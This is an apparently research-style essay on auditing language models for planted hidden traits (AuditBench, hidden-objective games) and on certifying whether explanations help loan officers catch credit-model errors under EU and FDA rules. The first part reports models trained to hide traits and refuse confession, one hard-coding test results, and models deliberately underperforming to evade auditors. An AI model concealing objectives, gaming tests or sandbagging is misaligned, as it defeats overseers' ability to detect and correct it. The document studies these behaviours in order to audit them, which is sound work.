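In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden trait and ask auditors who don't know the trait to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. Karvonen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that tools for reading a model's internals can help auditors, but four teams working on one model are too few to rank tools. In another game from 2025, auditors who could prompt the models but not inspect their internals failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

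People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 traits, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the trait from sample conversations and others from fictional documents about it. They then trained every version not to confess its trait.

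The investigator examined each version 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if an AI judge decided that at least one guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has it write users' messages | 53.2% |
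| Chat, plus a helper that supplies the first words of its answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to its activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second AI wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without the second AI, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them. It never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A human auditor who understood the technique might use it without a second AI's help, so the advantage of these tools may partly reflect the weaknesses of the investigator, a small AI model.

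Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped with only some versions. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by almost 4 points on versions with the stronger training.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools did well on quick tests, used during development, of whether their output contained evidence about the trait, but did not help the investigator. This "tool-to-agent gap" resembles the gap between prediction tests and decisions. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder displayed features about the format of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the trait.

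Guo and colleagues measured a similar gap with their decision-theoretic framework. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, one of the models wrote a continuation, and the auditor judged whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations listed the one to five most important features from a sparse autoencoder. An ideal reasoner could get nearly all the available information from three features. The actual auditor gained nothing from one or two features, 2 percentage points of accuracy from three, and 4 points from five.

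A language model, Qwen3-14B, simulated these decisions, which Guo and colleagues call human. It also wrote the feature descriptions, which it might interpret more easily than a person would. The test used only two models, so the ideal reasoner could learn to tell them apart by differences unrelated to toxicity. Three features might reveal much less about a model outside the experiment.

A high success rate in an auditing game shows that an auditor can find traits like the planted ones when it knows one is present. Every AuditBench model had a planted trait, so the success rates do not show how often the investigator would wrongly report a trait in a normal model. Such false alarms are a real risk because models under the honesty treatment often confessed to faults they did not have. To measure them, researchers could mix in models without planted traits and ask the auditor whether each model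 has one.

### Whether planted traits resemble unplanned ones

Brief training on a single trait changes only a small part of a model's internal representations, and those changes can be easy to read. Karvonen and colleagues describe models trained to keep a word secret. Auditors can find the word by looking for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the conversation. A trait that arises unintentionally during ordinary training may leave no such trace. In CHIVE's cases, the cause of the behavior was often a detail of the prompt that the auditor could already see, such as the names "max" and "min".

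Karvonen and colleagues think this may explain why tools that helped with planted traits did not help on their test. The comparison gives this explanation some support, but the tasks also differed. An auditor in a game searches for an unknown trait, while CHIVE's predictors knew the behavior and judged a proposed cause. A tool could be good for searching but poor for judging causes, whether or not the behavior was planted. Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving predictors the edit test on AuditBench's models. If the tools helped there but not with ordinary models, the behavior's origin would be the more likely explanation.

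The investigator's success rate depends heavily on how the trait was planted. Across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of AuditBench model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, nine of 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than about 2 points. Nobody knows which kind most resembles a model with an unplanned trait, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds.

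AuditBench could also make human studies easier, because a person who has learned one model's planted trait can still audit a model with a different one. If the best tool helped people as much as it helped the AI investigator, raising success from 35.5% to 58%, researchers would need about 73 audits with the tool and 73 without it to have 80% power to detect the improvement, assuming the audits are independent. Nineteen people could do this by auditing eight models each, half of them with the tool, in random order. Such a study would show only whether the tool helps people find planted traits, not unplanned ones.

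## Deciding what can be certified

Suppose the bank returns to its original credit model and adds an explanation that lists the main reasons for each recommendation, with the figures the model used. A regulator or a rejected applicant may ask how the bank knows that the explanation helps officers catch mistakes. The bank needs to work out how much it can claim from its evidence. It can use Michael Kane's argument-based approach to validation, which test developers use for exams and clinical assessments.

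### Kane's chain of inferences

*Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes the two stages of Kane's approach. The bank would first write an interpretive argument, stating how it intends to use a score and every inference that leads from the score to that use. It would then build the validity argument by weighing the evidence for each inference. Writing the claim first makes it harder to adjust it later to fit the favorable results.

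*Validation of educational assessments* sets out four inferences, any of which may fail. A driving test relies on all four. The examiner's marks have to reflect what the driver did (scoring). Marks from one route and one examiner have to reflect how she would do on other routes with other examiners (generalization). How she drives during tests has to reflect how she drives alone (extrapolation). Finally, the evidence has to justify giving her a license (implications, or use).

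Kane's framework supports decisions about the person who takes the test, as *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* points out. The bank's claim is about an explanation, that "this explanation helps these reviewers catch this system's errors." "Helps" implies a comparison, so every inference has to hold for the difference between officers with and without the explanation. If the test files are easier than everyday files, for example, both groups will catch more errors than they would in everyday work, but the difference between them may still be the same.

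| Step | Evidence needed | Strongest rebuttal | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Right answers that do not come from the AI, and a count of needless overrides | The score rewards agreement with the AI | The gain disappears when independent experts supply the answers |
| Generalization | Many officers and many different errors | A few unusual errors produced the result | The gain disappears with new officers or new errors |
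| Extrapolation | A trial in the live queue, then monitoring | Officers read the explanation only because they were in a study | Officers at work catch no more errors with it than without it |
| Use | The cost of each kind of mistake, the time taken, and the alternatives | A cheaper change would do as much | Needless overrides do more harm than the extra catches prevent |

Strength at one step cannot make up for weakness at another. These rebuttals apply to two experiments described earlier. The sleep scorers' apparent gain depended on an answer key made from the annotations used to train the AI, and the Siemens result rests on errors from only five circuit boards.

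The Center for Assessment's *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice* warns that a validity argument with a full network of claims, warrants and qualifiers may overwhelm people and stop them from doing any validity studies. A bank can therefore start with the four rows above.

### With only a prediction test

Suppose the bank has run an excellent forward-simulation test. It randomly assigned 200 loan officers to study the model's past recommendations with or without the explanation, then asked them to predict the model's outputs on new files, half of which the model got wrong. Officers who had studied the explanation predicted 80% of the outputs correctly, compared with 70% for the others (95% interval for the gain, 6 to 14 points).

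| Step | Evidence | Does the inference hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Officers' predictions matched the model's outputs more often | No, because the score does not record caught errors |
| Generalization | 200 officers and new files | Only for predicting the model |
| Extrapolation | None | Unknown |
| Use | None | Unknown |

The chain of inference stops at scoring, because an officer can predict a wrong recommendation without noticing that it is wrong. Surrogate evidence could avoid this problem, but nobody has published enough comparable trials.

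The bank can still make the smaller claim that the explanation helps its officers predict this version of the model. That would justify choosing this explanation for a trial. Similarly, *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* applies Kane's four inferences to a checklist for setting up a surgical robot, and concludes that the evidence supports using the checklist to help trainees improve but not yet to accredit them.

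### With an expert trial and live monitoring

Now suppose the bank runs a trial on the errors this explanation seems most likely to expose. If the model received the wrong income, an officer who sees the figure among the reasons can check it against the payslip. Such an explanation does not have to teach her about the model, so a crossover trial suits it. Eighty officers each review 500 live files with the explanation and 500 without it, in random order. In one file out of 50, software has altered an income or debt figure enough to change the model's recommendation. (All the numbers here are invented.)

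| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 320 of 800 (40%) | 440 of 800 (55%) | 15 points (10 to 20) |
| Other recommendations overridden | 1,176 of 39,200 (3.0%) | 1,294 of 39,200 (3.3%) | 0.3 points (0.1 to 0.5) |

These intervals assume that the explanation helps all officers about equally. If it helps some much more than others, they should be wider.

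The bank then gives everyone the explanation and keeps planting errors, but at a lower rate. In the first six months, officers catch 324 of 600 planted errors, or 54%. An audit of 3,000 randomly chosen files also finds 30 natural data errors, of which officers had caught 15.

| Step | Evidence | Does the inference hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The software records which figures it altered | Yes, for wrong income and debt figures |
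| Generalization | 80 officers and hundreds of different errors | Yes, for this bank's officers |
| Extrapolation | Live files, then six months of monitoring | Provisionally |
| Use | Costs of missed errors and needless overrides | Yes for showing the explanation, no for relying on review to make the model safe |

The extrapolation from planted to natural errors is provisional because natural errors are scarce. Catching 15 of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 33% to 67%, so natural errors could be considerably harder to catch than planted ones. Monitoring also can't show how many errors officers would have caught without the explanation, so the estimate of a 15-point effect still comes from the trial.

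The explanation is worth showing if missing a data error is more than twice as bad as needlessly overriding a recommendation. If 1% of files contain a natural data error, 10,000 files contain 100 of them. The explanation helps officers catch 15 more of these errors, but it also leads them to override about 30 more recommendations on the other files. Treating all 30 of those overrides as needless overstates the harm, because some of the unaltered files in the trial contained natural errors.

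If the bank considers a missed error five times as bad as a needless override, the explanation prevents harm equal to 45 needless overrides per 10,000 files (95% interval 11 to 80), which supports keeping the display.

The evidence does not support telling a regulator that the model is safe because officers review its recommendations. The officers still miss 45 of every 100 data errors, and the trial did not test other kinds of error.

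### A sample certificate

On this evidence, the bank could issue the following certificate.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The explanation helps the users below catch the errors below |
| Users | This bank's consumer-loan officers, with the training given in the trial |
| Task | Reviewing consumer-loan recommendations at the pace of the trial |
| System | Credit model 3.2 with explanation display 1.4 |
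| Errors covered | Recommendations changed by a wrong income or debt figure |
| Errors not covered | All others, including unfair treatment and accurate data that the model weighs badly |
| Effect | 55% of covered errors caught instead of 40%, a gain of 15 points (95% interval 10 to 20) |
| Cost | 0.3 points more of other recommendations overridden (0.1 to 0.5) |
| Covered errors still missed | 45% |
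| Permitted use | Deciding whether to show officers the explanation |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if the model, the cases or the officers' skill change as set out below |

A change to the model or the display ends the certificate, because the new version may make different errors or give reasons that no longer include the wrong figure. The bank could renew the certificate without repeating the whole trial, by planting a new batch of errors for a smaller group of officers and checking that the gain is still there.

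A change in the mix of cases can end the certification even if officers perform as well as before. If the bank considers a missed error five times as bad as a needless override, the explanation is worth using only while at least 0.4% of files contain a data error. Below that rate, the harm from extra needless overrides outweighs the benefit of catching a few more errors. An influx of self-employed applicants, whose income is harder to verify from a payslip, would also take the bank outside the conditions of the trial.

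Loss of skill is harder to notice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research suggesting that automating part of a task can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. Officers who get used to checking the listed figures might stop reading the rest of the file. If their catch rate without the explanation then fell from 40% to 25% while their rate with it stayed at 55%, the measured gain would double, although they would be no better at their job. The certificate should therefore set a minimum for unaided performance, which the bank can check by occasionally hiding the display from a random group of officers.

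The bank also needs a rule for suspending the certificate between renewals. Suppose it plants 300 errors each quarter and suspends the certificate if officers catch fewer than half. If the true catch rate is still 55%, the bank will suspend the certificate wrongly about 5% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 45%, the bank will detect the fall about 95% of the time. With only 30 planted errors, the bank would miss such a fall more than a quarter of the time.

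### What current rules require

Neither the European nor the American rules on reviewing software recommendations require evidence this detailed, or any evidence that an explanation improves decisions.

As of 27 July 2026, the text of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Providers must deliver each system in a way that enables its overseers to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

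A provider could argue that it has done this with an explanation, a training course and an override button. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not require a comparison with people who have no explanation. One could read "effectively" as requiring results, much as the European Data Protection Supervisor calls oversight effective only if it improves outcomes, but a bank following that reading would have to choose its own measure.

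The bank also has more time than it expected. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that safety law regulates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Some systems that public authorities use have until 2 August 2030 (FEDIL, *AI Act update*).

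The European Commission proposed the postponement, citing delays in appointing authorities and a lack of harmonized standards, the technical documents that would describe how providers can comply. Those standards could still specify how to measure whether overseers catch errors.

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), interprets these criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

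FDA recommends meeting this criterion by describing in plain language how developers built and validated the algorithm, which inputs it uses, and how it applied its logic to the patient. The software should also point out missing or corrupted data. This advice is sensible because it gives clinicians things to check against the patient's record. FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions, reasoning that clinicians would not have time to review the reasons for a recommendation, though the only study it cites on automation bias is a 2004 conference paper.

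The guidance says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", and does not address whether clinicians who review the basis catch more errors. At a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency has no specific recommendations on what testing would show that software meets the criterion. He added that software using a large language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. A particular risk with such software would be written reasons that sound convincing but misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

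Software that analyzes medical images fails the first criterion, so a program that puts heat maps on X-rays remains a device. Makers of many such devices run human-factors validation, which tests whether people can use the finished product safely. Representative users perform critical tasks under realistic conditions, and the manufacturer investigates any mistakes that could cause serious harm. FDA guidance from 2016 recommends at least 15 participants from each user group.

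This test comes closer to the bank's trial because it records what people do. A manufacturer could make "notice that the AI has missed a lesion" one of the critical tasks. But the test is meant to find dangerous design faults, and 15 people are too few to measure how often users fail. Even if all 15 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. The test also does not normally compare users who see an explanation with users who see only the AI's output, so it cannot show that the explanation helped.

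### The case for a bounded certificate

Medicine and professional testing both limit what they certify. Regulators approve a drug for particular patients at a particular dose, after trials that provide little evidence about other patients. *Assessing professional competence in optometry*, which reviews an exam for optometrists, notes that a test may be valid only for some purposes and contexts. Licensing bodies still use such exams because they have to decide who may practice, and they can defend a decision based on evidence that the exam is valid for that purpose.

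*Redeveloping a workplace-based assessment program for physicians using Kane's validity framework* shows how a limited purpose keeps validation manageable. A Canadian medical regulator wanted to give physicians feedback on their practice and identify those who needed follow-up, so its researchers collected evidence that the feedback was useful and that decisions about follow-up were sound. They did not have to show that the assessment measured everything that makes a good doctor.

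By the same reasoning, the bank does not have to settle whether explanations help people in general. A certificate can cover one display, one group of officers and one kind of error, even though results across experiments are mixed. A bank without a certificate will probably still tell customers that a person reviews every decision. That tells them less than "officers miss 45% of these errors", though it sounds more reassuring.

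The comparison with medicine has limits. A drug stays the same after approval, but a bank may update its model every few months, so the model could change before the bank has collected enough evidence to certify it. A lender with five loan officers would have too few people to run the trial. And if nobody can establish the right answer, as in many audits of language models, the decisions can't be scored and there is nothing to certify. Certification is most realistic for a stable system that has many users and makes errors somebody can recognize.

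### How a certificate could protect a bad system

Green would object that a certificate like this may do harm even if all its numbers are correct. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. He argues that research gives little reason to expect people to provide any of this oversight reliably, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected.

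One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a tool can't improve decisions if it isn't allowed to change them.

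Oversight can also shift blame. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In Green's view, the people who chose to use the system were more responsible for the arrest than the officers who acted on its output.

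His evidence about explanations is less decisive than his conclusion suggests. It comes partly from experiments with online workers, including the apartment-pricing study and the tests with beer and book reviews. The later factory experiment shows that explanations can help, but it doesn't refute his default of assuming that oversight doesn't work until someone shows that it does.

Green's own proposal calls for much of the evidence in the certificate. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to test how people use it, first with laypeople and then with practitioners in a laboratory, and plan how to monitor them after adoption. He found no policy that required such tests before deployment. The certificate also partly addresses his concern about blame. If the bank has stated in advance that officers miss 45% of data errors, it cannot easily treat each miss as an officer's personal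 failure.

His deeper objection still stands. He argues that even perfect oversight would leave some systems unjust and make them harder to oppose. Suppose the bank's model underrates applicants from certain neighborhoods because it learned from decades of biased lending. Officers who correct a wrong income figure don't remove this bias, because the model still applies it to the corrected data. The certificate lists unfair treatment among the errors it does not cover, but the bank may advertise only that its human oversight is certified.

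Explanations can already have this kind of effect under FDA's fourth criterion. Letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation helps take software outside device regulation, even if nobody has measured whether clinicians notice the software's mistakes. The law limits the risk by denying this exemption to software that analyzes images, and FDA also denies it to software for urgent decisions. Still, for software that qualifies, an untested explanation helps replace the review a regulator would otherwise do.

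Taken alone, though, the argument about legitimacy would count against any improvement to a system that might be unjust. If the bank is going to use the model anyway, applicants are better off when officers catch more of its errors. Green's proposal addresses this by starting with whether an agency should use the algorithm at all, and by requiring a public or democratically accountable body to approve the decision. A private bank doesn't answer to a city council, so its regulator would have to give that approval. The regulator could use the certificate to check how many errors remain after review, but would need separate evidence about fairness and about whether a model should make these recommendations.

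It should also ask about alternatives. Green argues that policymakers who do not trust an algorithm without frequent human correction should improve it or stop using it. In 10,000 files with 100 data errors, officers miss 60 errors without the explanation and 45 with it. If the bank automatically checked incomes against payroll records and removed half of the errors before the model ran, officers would miss only 30 without the explanation and about 22 with it. If the check removed two-thirds of the errors, the error rate would fall below 0.4%, and the bank would do better to remove the explanation.
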